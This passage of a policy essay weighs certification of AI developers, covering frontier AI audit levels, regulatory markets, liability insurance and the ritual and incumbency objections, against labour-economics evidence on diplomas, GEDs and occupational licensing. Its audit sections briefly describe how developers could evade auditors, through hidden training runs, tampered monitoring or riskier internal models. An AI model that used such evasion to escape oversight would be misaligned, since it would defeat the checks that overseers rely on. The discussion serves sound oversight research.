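To estimate how this affects who gets work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete once price mattered more. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for weaker work. The simulation isolates the loss of the signal and does not measure actual hiring after 2022, when AI was also changing what freelancers could do and which tasks employers outsourced.

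A cover letter is not a credential, since no recognised body vouches for it. But certification often involves a lot of writing, so the finding suggests a problem for AI certificates, although this is again an inference. A careless developer can now have a language model draft its risk assessments and safety policies in an afternoon. An auditor who judges a developer mainly by such documents is in the same position as the employers on Freelancer.com. Tests that the auditor runs on the system itself should be harder to pass without doing the work.

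### Ability or means

Spence and Bourdieu agree that some of a credential's value comes from holding it, regardless of what the holder knows. In Spence's model, a Group II worker earns twice as much with education as without it, despite learning nothing from it. For Bourdieu, a graduate still benefits from a degree after forgetting what the course taught.

In Spence's example the more productive workers can get the credential most easily, while in Bourdieu's theory it is children from families with money and time. Suppose education cost rich applicants *y*/2 and poor applicants *y*, and both groups contained the same mixture of good and bad workers. With *r* at 1.5, the rich would study and the poor would not. The employer would soon notice that the educated workers produced no more than the others, and would stop paying them extra. So in Spence's model, a credential that sorted people only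 by wealth could not last if the employer hired people with and without it. It could last if employers hired only graduates, because then, as Collins argued, the people they turned away would never get to show what they could do.

Spence also noted that employers may judge women by their experience of women and men by their experience of men. The two groups can then face different education requirements, say 1.9 for women and 1.1 for men, even if they are equally productive and education costs them the same, so an able woman has to spend more on education than an equally able man to earn the same wage.

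An AI certificate could sort developers by wealth as well as by care. The earlier illustration assumed that the certificate was worth $7 million to every developer, but it might be worth only $3 million to a start-up with few customers and $50 million to a very large company. If certification still cost careful developers $4 million and careless ones $10 million, a careful start-up would not apply, but a careless large company would. Customers would then learn more about the size of certified developers than about their safety. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare certified and uncertified developers of similar size.

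## The arguments for and against certifying AI

Supporters of certification usually start from Akerlof's problem of hidden quality, since customers can't tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed plan for telling the two apart. They want independent experts to check developers' claims about safety and security, using information that the public never sees. The plan covers frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. (The paper has 48 authors, and some work for organisations that could carry out such audits, such as METR and Apollo Research.)

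### Why publishing more is not enough

Developers could publish more about their systems, as Brundage and colleagues think they should, but some details have to stay secret. A full account of how a developer stops its model from helping to make biological weapons would help people get around those safeguards. Published test results rarely give the exact test conditions, and readers can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. A developer may also keep its most dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders can't test them.

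Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used. Outsiders can still find safety problems that developers miss. British and American government institutes found such problems when they tested some models before release, and the developers then fixed them. But a private auditor who hopes for repeat business might not press developers as hard as these public bodies did.

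How much an auditor can find depends on what they have access to. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. "White-box" access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its design and its training data, and "grey-box" access lies in between. Auditors also need versions of the model without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past them. Higher levels of assurance require internal documents, interviews with staff and records of computing power. If a developer can't account for a large block of computing time, it may have trained a model it didn't disclose.

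Such access could expose trade secrets, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or that each auditor see only part of the sensitive material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's material hidden from the other, but only on small systems outside production.

### Why audit the whole company

A test of one model can be accurate and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

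- The auditor examines the company's best-known product, while a riskier model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions.
- The model stays the same but its surroundings change. The developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, and the test no longer describes what customers use.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps.
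- The public product is secure but the company's internal network is not. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

They therefore want auditors to look at the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would leave out effects such as the gradual loss of skills across society, which are hard to trace to any one developer.

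### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits of this kind vary greatly in depth, and anyone relying on one needs to know how deep it went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", a small team examines a single system. The team has black-box access to several versions, can switch off safety filters, and sees a few internal documents. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and might report, for example, that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It takes the company's statements largely at face value, so it can't tell whether staff follow the written policies. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

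At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they are examining is the one customers get, and compare records of release decisions with what staff say in interviews. This should reveal sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical, so they could miss a secret training run.

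At AAL-3, "high assurance", auditors have white-box access to every model, may examine anything, and review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must pay them. The auditors should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but they could still miss deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for a company that will cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

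| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

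Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

They also want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it covers. A significant change to either would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditors had reviewed the model again. This would help because a developer can alter a model overnight, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as significant.

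### Regulatory markets

An auditor can check whether a system meets a requirement, but someone has to decide what to require. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, argue that neither governments nor industry can do this well alone, because governments are too slow and lack the technical knowledge, while industry has the knowledge but is not elected. ISO's technical report on bias in AI, for example, sets out statistical measures of bias, although in most of the economy judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's first fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

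In a scheme first published in 2019, a government states the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer has to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods and compete on cost and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete on leniency, because any regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark give the example of biological weapons. The government announces that by a certain date every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, whose staff try to make models misbehave. To get a licence, a company has to convince a group of experts that its tests justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts at first judge what "high confidence" means case by case, then add more precise requirements as they learn.

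Private regulators could also work across borders. One country might accept a regulator that uses panels of ordinary people to judge whether a facial recognition system treats different groups fairly, while another might accept only statistical tests. A developer could choose a regulator licensed in every country where it wanted to sell, and the governments would not have to agree on a common rule.

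American politicians have taken up the idea. The non-profit Fathom promotes a voluntary version in which governments authorise "independent verification organisations". *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of these organisations, and that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one.

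A regulatory market needs a government that can tell a strict private regulator from a lenient one. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes a government powerful enough to make AI companies use a private regulator, and leaves it to the government to set the regulators' incentives. Weil objects that a government with enough expertise to police private regulators would have much less need of them. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government only has to check outcomes, which should be easier than inventing methods. This works for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents, but less well for biological weapons, where a good outcome is an attack that never happens and officials would again have to judge the regulators' methods.

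### The objection that certificates become a ritual

Sociologists have long doubted that formal procedures describe what organisations do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt structures that society considers rational because this brings them legitimacy and resources. The structures may not suit the daily work, so the organisation separates the two. Sociologists call this decoupling, and it does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan wrote that people rely on "confidence and good faith" instead of inspection.

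Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a similar argument about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch all of an organisation's work, so they check the systems it uses to control that work. The organisation then learns to produce records that auditors can check.

Suppose an AI developer requires a safety committee to approve every release. When deadlines get tight, the committee starts signing the approval forms a week after each launch. The company still has a committee, a policy and a complete set of forms, so an auditor who reads only these would find nothing wrong.

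A bad audit could be worse than none. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned of "audit-washing", in which inadequate audits give false assurance and can excuse the harms they claim to reduce. They asked policymakers to settle basic questions first, including who should conduct audits, but didn't want to abandon them. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* is harsher, describing fairness audits of AI systems as theatre that gives companies legitimacy and pointing out that algorithms still cause harm despite the audits. Continued harm doesn't by itself show that the audits failed, since there might have been more without them.

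Brundage and colleagues take the objection seriously and cite Enron and Wirecard, companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to choose their own tests and follow up anything suspicious. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat some of the work. In the safety committee example, an AAL-2 auditor would compare the dates on the forms with the release dates and ask the engineers what happened.

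The reply to the ritual objection depends on audits at AAL-2 or above, because an AAL-1 audit probably wouldn't support it. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was feasible. The sceptics will have been right if customers treat an AAL-1 report as proof of safe practice.

### The objection that certificates protect incumbents

Economists also worry that certificates will work too well for the companies that hold them. The classic statement of this worry is in Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Besides certification and licensing, Friedman considered a milder control, registration, which only lists people's names, as when a taxi driver has to display a number so that a passenger can report a theft. His example of certification was accountancy. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a test could call themselves certified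 public accountants.

Friedman noticed that members of a trade, rather than its customers, usually ask for licensing laws, because a barber cares much more about the rules for barbers than a man who gets a haircut once a month. Members of the trade then run the system. Friedman quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that three-quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed members of the occupation. Requirements also tend to grow. In 1929, none of the eighteen states in one study required barbers to attend a barber college. By the time Gellhorn wrote, states typically required at least a thousand hours of instruction, followed by an apprenticeship.

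Friedman objected less to certification than to licensing, because customers who think certified accountants charge too much can hire uncertified ones. Suppose certified accountants charge $150 an hour and others charge $100. If the certified accountants make their exam needlessly hard and push their price up to $250, many clients will decide that the title isn't worth the difference. Certification also gives customers the information they need to avoid bad practitioners, so Friedman thought it met nearly all the usual arguments for licensing. But he doubted that governments needed to provide it, because private testing laboratories, department stores and universities already vouched for quality. He also warned that trades that get certification will then press for licensing.

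Applying this to AI is an inference, but the parallel is close. A $450,000 audit would cost less than 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, and 15% for a start-up that takes in $3 million. Large developers could welcome a requirement that kept small rivals out, much as Collins said degree requirements keep out people who could have learned on the job.

Brundage and colleagues would limit this harm by auditing only frontier developers, which are mostly rich. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, which addresses Friedman's complaint about boards made up of practitioners. Neither measure would stop hospitals or government departments from demanding the same certificate from a small company that builds much less powerful systems.

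Friedman also accepted one argument for licences. If an incompetent doctor harms only the patient, he thought, that is a matter between the two of them. But if the doctor's mistake starts an epidemic, it harms people who never chose the doctor, and a licence might be justified. Weil argues that much of the risk from frontier AI also falls on third parties, for example when a model attacks a company that has nothing to do with its developer or user. Customers won't pay enough to prevent harm to strangers. So although Friedman's general argument favours voluntary certificates, his exception gives some support to compulsory ones for the most dangerous systems, but not for AI tools that can harm only the buyer.

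### The objection that it is too early

AI auditors have had much less knowledge to work from than building inspectors, who know roughly what makes a staircase dangerous. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, and concluded that audits were so poorly defined that it was hard to verify a company's claim to have had one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found no consensus on how to perform these audits and warned that their quality would vary between auditors.

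The AI Evaluator Forum has since published a standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as conflicts of interest and evaluators' access. But it doesn't specify how safe a system has to be, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in January 2026 that frontier AI still lacked generally accepted audit criteria that were detailed enough.

Regulators who insist on precise tests may end up measuring the wrong thing, and developers have a reason to train for any score they need in order to sell. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it ought to answer. Developers know exactly what they have to do, but Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality and cost of the systems remains unknown.

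Copying an institution from another industry may not help either. Brundage and colleagues think AI can learn from FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Frazier (2026) disagrees in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, and notes that nobody has yet written the textbook on AI policy.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that waiting can cause harm. The United States did not require approval of new drugs until after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Brundage and colleagues would like auditors to be in place before AI causes a disaster. The second is that an auditor can do useful work without a complete science of AI safety. If a developer says that it tested a model for a month before release and that two executives approved the results, an auditor can check whether this is true.

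The second reply is more convincing, but it justifies only certifying that a company did what it promised. Brundage and colleagues admit that such a certificate is worth little if the company promised little, so they also want audits against outside standards. That again raises the question of what those standards should require. The objection is therefore weak against audits of facts, but much stronger against certifying that a system is safe.

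### Liability instead of certificates

Some critics would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause and leave them to decide how to prevent it. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to reduce risk by any means that works, including ones no auditor has thought of. But a developer can't pay more than it owns, so Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance.

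The insurer would then take over the auditor's job. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays can win business by being lenient. Weil compares this to the behaviour of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer has to pay the claims if it is too lenient, and loses the client to a competitor if it is too strict. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an auditor and refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which it can do without understanding AI. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would make the insurer reassess the risk.

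The usual reply is that insurers and courts need audited facts before they can do any of this. Fortune (2026) published an argument that insurance for frontier AI has developed slowly because insurers have no trusted outside source on catastrophic risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls on governments to license verification organisations for much the same reason. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and that the cyber insurance market struggled until standard security assessments were introduced. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could also use an auditor's record from before the accident.

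Weil answers that insurers have covered new risks without much data before. They insured satellites before any had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of a risk, which gives a developer a reason to let evaluators examine its systems. The two sides are close on this point, and Weil also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with 47 others. Both sides expect specialists to examine AI systems, and they differ mainly on who should employ the specialists.

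Weil admits that insurance can't deal with the very largest risks. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and it has little reason to investigate. For disasters on this scale, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the bill, having the government cover some losses, and awarding punitive damages after near misses. He would also keep some public oversight, so the main alternative to certification still needs someone to check the most dangerous systems directly.

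Some proposals would combine the two approaches by giving certified developers protection from lawsuits. Weil opposes full protection because it rewards developers for doing only what earns the certificate. Brundage and colleagues also warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Six questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how far a government should restrict what companies may sell. Most of them, though, depend on facts:

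1. **What does the market pay for?** If employers and customers pay for the skill, a worthless certificate should lose its price. If they pay for the certificate itself, it can go on earning money for years.
2. **Do credentials track competence?** Supporters assume that certified people and companies do better work on average. The ritual objection predicts little difference.
3. **Who pays the certifier?** Everyone agrees that payment by the certified party is a temptation. They disagree about whether licences, inspections and the fear of a bad reputation are enough to counter it.
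4. **Can anyone examine an AI system or its developer well enough?** An auditor may lack the access or the scientific methods, and the system may have changed by the time the report appears.
5. **What gives a certificate its value?** It could come from customers, insurers, courts or a legal requirement, and Friedman's objection applies with most force to the last.
6. **Who is fit to certify?** Auditors need to understand AI thoroughly, but many of the people who do have worked for the developers or own shares in them.

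## Does the market pay for the skill or for the certificate?

White Americans in their mid-twenties who had finished high school earned about 70% more in 1990–91 than those who had dropped out, according to survey data in Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*. Among people with similar test scores at school, the gap was about 46%. Some of the remaining gap may be payment for the diploma and some for qualities the tests missed, such as punctuality. Comparing graduates with dropouts can't separate the two, because graduates also tend to have more skill.

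Researchers therefore compare people with the same skill, only some of whom hold the certificate, such as those who scored just above and just below a pass mark. This is also a good test of Bourdieu's theory, which treats the pass mark as a "magical threshold". Earnings should jump at the pass mark if employers pay for the certificate, and should be about the same on either side if they pay for the skill.

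### Just above and just below the pass mark

Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, ran this test on school exit exams in Texas and Florida. Pupils had to pass the exam to get a diploma, and those who failed could retake it several times. Clark and Martorell compared the later earnings of pupils who barely passed and barely failed at the last sitting before graduation. They found "little evidence of diploma signaling effects", in the words of Clark's summary.

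In Spence's model, an employer who sees only the diploma pays a graduate who barely passed as much as any other graduate, so earnings should have jumped sharply at the pass mark. The lack of a jump suggests that employers either paid little attention to the diploma or learned enough from interviews, references and the first weeks of work to see that pupils just above and just below the mark were alike. The result applies to pupils who were near the pass mark at their last attempt, and employers may treat a law degree differently.

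The evidence on the GED, a certificate that American dropouts can earn by passing five tests, is more mixed. In 1990, New York and Florida required an average of 45 and at least 40 on each test. Many other states required the same average but only 35 on each test. Someone whose lowest score was 37 could therefore earn a GED in Arizona but not in New York.

Tyler and his co-authors used these differences to study about 80,000 people who took the tests in 1990, when they were 16 to 21. The table gives average 1995 earnings for white test takers in one of their comparisons.

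| Scores | States with the lower pass mark | New York and Florida | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score 35–39, average at least 45 | $9,628 (GED) | $7,849 (no GED) | $1,779 |
| Lowest score 40 or more, average at least 45 | $9,981 (GED) | $9,676 (GED) | $305 |

The second row shows how much more people earned in the lenient states when everyone had the certificate. Subtracting it from the first row leaves a gain of $1,473 a year from the GED, or about 19%. Allowing for statistical error, the gain could be between about $140 and $2,800. Another comparison, which used states with an even lower pass mark, gave $1,531. A third gave $907, but Tyler and colleagues considered that an underestimate because some of the people counted as having failed had passed later. None of the comparisons found a significant gain for minority dropouts.

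The gain for white dropouts also took time to appear. In the table's comparison, GED holders earned less than the others for the first two years and more later. This delay is odd for a signal, which should matter most at the start, when employers know least about a worker. One possible explanation is that the certificate helped people get jobs with better training. Further education can't account for much of the gain, since the least skilled GED holders in another survey had completed less than a sixth of a year of college by age 28.

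Later research has mostly found smaller effects. Jepsen, Mueser and Troske (2016), in *Labor Market Returns to the GED Using Regression Discontinuity Analysis*, compared people on either side of the pass mark in Missouri, correcting for the many who fail and retake the tests. They found no significant effect on women's earnings and, for men, a gain in the second year that didn't last. The correction matters because, if researchers use only final scores, the people just above the pass mark include those who kept trying until they passed, while those just below it are the ones who gave up. Persistence could then explain a difference in pay. The same problem may have inflated the earlier estimates, because the New York and Florida records contained only the best scores of people who had passed or stopped trying.

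In *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, Lofstrom and Tyler (2008) studied Texas, which raised its pass mark in 1997. They compared people who had passed under the old standard with people who later got the same scores and failed, and found no sign that the certificate had raised earnings. They suspected that employers had learned to discount a Texas GED after years of a low pass mark. That would fit Spence's theory, in which a certificate that is too easy to get loses its value. But Texas was the largest of the states with the lowest pass mark in the earlier study, where white holders seemed to gain $1,531, so the explanation is far from certain.

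### What employers learn on the job

A pass mark shows what a certificate is worth to people who score close to it. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, tried to divide the whole return to schooling into skill and signal, using laws that made Norwegian children stay at school longer. An employer who knows about such a law won't treat the extra schooling as evidence of ability, because the worker had no choice about it. Any rise in that worker's pay should therefore reflect what the worker learned. An employer who doesn't know about the law will pay for the signal too. They assumed that employers in central municipalities knew about the law and that employers elsewhere didn't. They estimated a return to education of 7.9%, with 70% of it coming from higher productivity and 30% from signalling. The split depends on that assumption about what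 employers knew.

Employers also learn more about workers the longer they employ them. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, followed the wages of 2,976 young American men who had all taken an aptitude test. Their employers normally couldn't see the scores. If employers first judge people by their schooling and then by their work, the effect of schooling on wages should fall over time and the effect of the hidden test score should rise.

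As men gained experience, schooling had less effect on their wages and test scores had more. Among men with the same test score, an extra year of schooling raised wages by about 8.3% when they started work and by about 6% ten years later. A test score one standard deviation higher made no difference at the start but raised wages by about 7% after ten years. Employers would also rarely know what a worker's brother or sister earned, and men whose siblings earned more similarly started with no advantage but gained one as they got older.

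Abler men may have pulled ahead because they got more training. But better-educated workers usually get more training too, which should have made the effect of schooling grow over time rather than fall. The fall is only borderline statistically significant, though, and the study left out women.

When Altonji and Pierret ignored the hidden test scores, the average graduate's payoff from schooling hardly changed over ten years. Employers had been about right to expect more from graduates as a group, and they later learned which graduates were better or worse than their diplomas suggested. In an earlier paper, *Employer Learning and the Signaling Value of Education* (1996), Altonji and Pierret concluded that signalling could explain only a limited part of the return to education, even if employers learn fairly slowly.

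### Why a licence pays more

The results are very different for licences. *Estimating the Returns to Occupational Licensing* (Bamieh, Cintolesi and Pagliero, 2026) studied Italian law graduates around the pass mark of the bar exam. Those who became lawyers after barely passing earned €20,000 a year more than they would have in other occupations, a gain of 50%. The pass mark is a magical threshold here, but the law enforces it. Even an employer who can see that two candidates are equally good can't hire the one who failed the exam to work as a lawyer.

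The extra money may not be a reward for the title either. Bamieh and colleagues attribute it to risk, because a lawyer's income is less certain than the incomes law graduates can expect elsewhere. They reject the idea that the extra money comes from keeping competitors out.

Across whole economies the gap is smaller. The median licensed worker in the United States earned $25.00 an hour, compared with $18.80 for the median unlicensed worker, according to Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers*, but much of the difference comes from age, education and similar factors. Kleiner and Krueger's *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* used a survey of American workers to adjust for such differences. It first estimated the licence premium at about 14%, then at about 18% in the published version. Hartley and Kleiner's *Analyzing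 Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (2026) collected surveys from 44 countries and found premiums of 6 to 19%, depending on the method.

Kleiner and Krueger also found that government certification has a much smaller effect on pay than a licence. If employers were paying mainly for information about quality, a certificate based on a similar exam should raise pay nearly as much. The difference suggests that a good part of the licence premium comes from legal permission to work, although licensed and certified workers also do different jobs. According to Brookings, a licence that is harder to get than fully informed customers would want raises pay by reducing the number of people in the occupation, and those it shuts out crowd into lower-paid work. But economists haven't settled how much of the premium this explains. A Cato Institute brief on research by Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner left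 open whether licensed workers gain from restricted supply or from a reputation that customers value.

Licences do carry some information, and it may matter most to people whom employers would otherwise misjudge. Blair and Chung (2018), in *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing*, found smaller racial and gender wage gaps among licensed workers in the United States than among unlicensed ones. Black men gained most from licences that people with felony convictions can't get. An employer who wrongly suspects that a Black applicant has a criminal record can see from such a licence that he doesn't, but learns little from the same licence about a white applicant who was never suspected. On this account, the licence would be worth less if employers didn't hold that prejudice.

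Newer evidence roughly fits this. Kihwan Bae and colleagues (2025), whose work is summarised in another Cato Institute brief, found larger licence premiums for women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people without a college education. But they also concluded that licensing had increased earnings inequality between 1983 and 2019.

### Degrees for jobs that had not changed

Credentials can also decide who gets considered for a job, which wages don't show. Bourdieu and Collins both expected employers to ask for higher qualifications as more people acquired them. Fuller and Raman (2017) measured this in *Dismissed by Degrees*, using 26 million American job advertisements. In 2015, employers asked for a college degree in 67% of advertisements for production supervisors, but only 16% of the people already doing the job had one. More technical work may explain some of this gap of 51 percentage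 points, but hardly all of it.

Many companies have since announced that they no longer require degrees. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, checked whether the change affected whom these companies hired. The number of jobs for which employers dropped the requirement had grown almost fourfold since 2014, but the share of new workers without a degree in those jobs rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. That is roughly 97,000 extra people a year, or fewer than one in 700 American hires. Nearly half of the firms changed their advertisements but hired much as before.

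Managers may have kept preferring graduates out of habit, or because they had no other quick way to choose between 200 applications. In either case, the credential kept its value after the formal requirement ended. This is better evidence for Bourdieu than the studies of high-school diplomas, though some of the graduates may have been better at the job.

### Certificates in AI skills

There is little evidence on how much AI certificates add to pay, because most studies measure demand for the skill. In *Skills or Degree?* (2025), Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany found that British job advertisements listing AI skills offered 23% more pay, compared with 33% more for a doctorate. Advertisements that list experience in machine learning don't usually specify how applicants must prove it, so the 23% doesn't show how much a certificate adds to pay.

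*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring experiment in which about 1,700 recruiters in Britain and the United States chose between invented candidates for jobs as software engineers, graphic designers and office assistants. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. A formal certificate gave a further benefit mainly to office assistants, for whom it partly made up for being older or having less education. A likely reason is that software engineers can show recruiters their code and designers have portfolios, but office assistants have little to show except the certificate. The experiment measured only invitations to interview, so it doesn't show how a certificate affects pay.

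### From wages to AI systems

None of these studies covered certificates for AI systems or developers, so applying them here is an inference. If customers behave like the employers in Altonji and Pierret's study, a certificate should matter most when a product is new, and less as customers collect their own records of how it performs.

Suppose a hospital thinks that 80% of certified developers are careful, but only 40% of uncertified ones. A careful developer's system makes one serious error in 10,000 uses on average, and a careless developer's makes five. Before the hospital has used a developer's system, a certificate raises its estimate of the probability that the developer is careful by 40 percentage points. If the system then makes one serious error in its first 10,000 uses, that probability rises to 98% with a certificate and 88% without, a difference of only 10 points. After 20,000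 uses and two errors, the difference is about one point.

Records are much less useful for rare disasters. If a failure happens once in a billion uses with a careful developer and five times in a billion with a careless one, the hospital learns almost nothing from 20,000 uses without a failure, and the certificate still counts for nearly the full 40 points. So certificates should keep their influence longest for the dangers where it is hardest to learn from experience whether the certificates were accurate.

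Certified developers could keep earning more because they were better, even if customers no longer relied on the certificate. The average graduate's advantage likewise lasted even as employers paid more attention to each man's work. The licence studies suggest another possible reason for higher prices. If a government made certification compulsory, certified developers could charge more simply because others weren't allowed to sell, and we couldn't infer from the higher price what customers thought of the certificate.

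The comparison with wages has limits, because two differences would make AI customers rely on certificates for longer than employers rely on diplomas. An employer watches a worker for years and bears the losses from the worker's mistakes. An AI customer may never hear about a failure that harms somebody else, so has less chance and less reason to learn from it. A developer can also replace the model, which makes the old usage record out of date.

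The pass-mark studies are also about school-level certificates held by people near the bottom of the range, and a hospital choosing an AI system may have far less information than an employer who can interview an applicant. Certifiers could keep the scores of developers that narrowly passed or failed. With enough applicants, researchers could then test the certificate's effect directly by comparing the two groups' later sales, as Clark and Martorell compared pupils' earnings.

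## Do professional credentials track competence?

A licence can raise its holder's pay without making the holder better at the job, so studies of wages can't show whether credentials track competence. Researchers have to measure the work itself, for example by counting how many patients die or by testing what pupils have learned. Some researchers compare people who have a credential with people who don't. Others study whether the public gets better work once the law requires the credential. The two comparisons can give different results, because a licensing law may also require training or discourage good people from applying.

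### Midwives

At the start of the twentieth century, American women usually gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife in charge, and most states let anyone work as a midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands and clothes. During those years, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began requiring midwives to have a licence.

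In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared the change in each state's maternal death rate after its midwife licensing law with the change over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same. They found that licensing cut maternal deaths by 7–8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if all the benefit went to their own patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

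Deaths from tetanus, and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, didn't fall, though they should have if the laws had only coincided with a general improvement in hygiene. Maternal deaths also hadn't begun to fall faster in these states before the laws took effect.

Many of the laws' requirements were basic. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult cases. Wisconsin required applicants to graduate from a midwifery school and pass an exam, with questions on how to tell whether the baby's position was normal during labour and on the symptoms of kidney trouble in pregnancy. Even the least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5%. The effect was about 9% in towns and cities but under 4% in the countryside, where there may have been none. By many accounts, officials enforced the laws much more strictly in urban areas.

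A more prestigious credential didn't necessarily mean safer care. Women who could afford a doctor increasingly chose one, yet studies from the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too often and attended births after seeing patients with infectious diseases. Doctors' harder cases may explain part of the difference, since midwives were supposed to call a doctor when something went wrong.

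The early laws introduced a licence where there had been none, whereas most modern disputes are about changing existing requirements. Anderson and colleagues note that earlier studies of such changes found little effect on consumers' health. Using American births from 1989 to 2021, Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20–30% when states licensed midwives who weren't nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. But those licences gave women a wider choice of midwife, so they aren't a repeat of the early laws.

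### Doctors

To become certified in internal medicine, American doctors take an exam set by the American Board of Internal Medicine. Supervisors also rate them during training against "milestones" in areas such as medical knowledge and communication. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared both measures with patient outcomes. They studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients.

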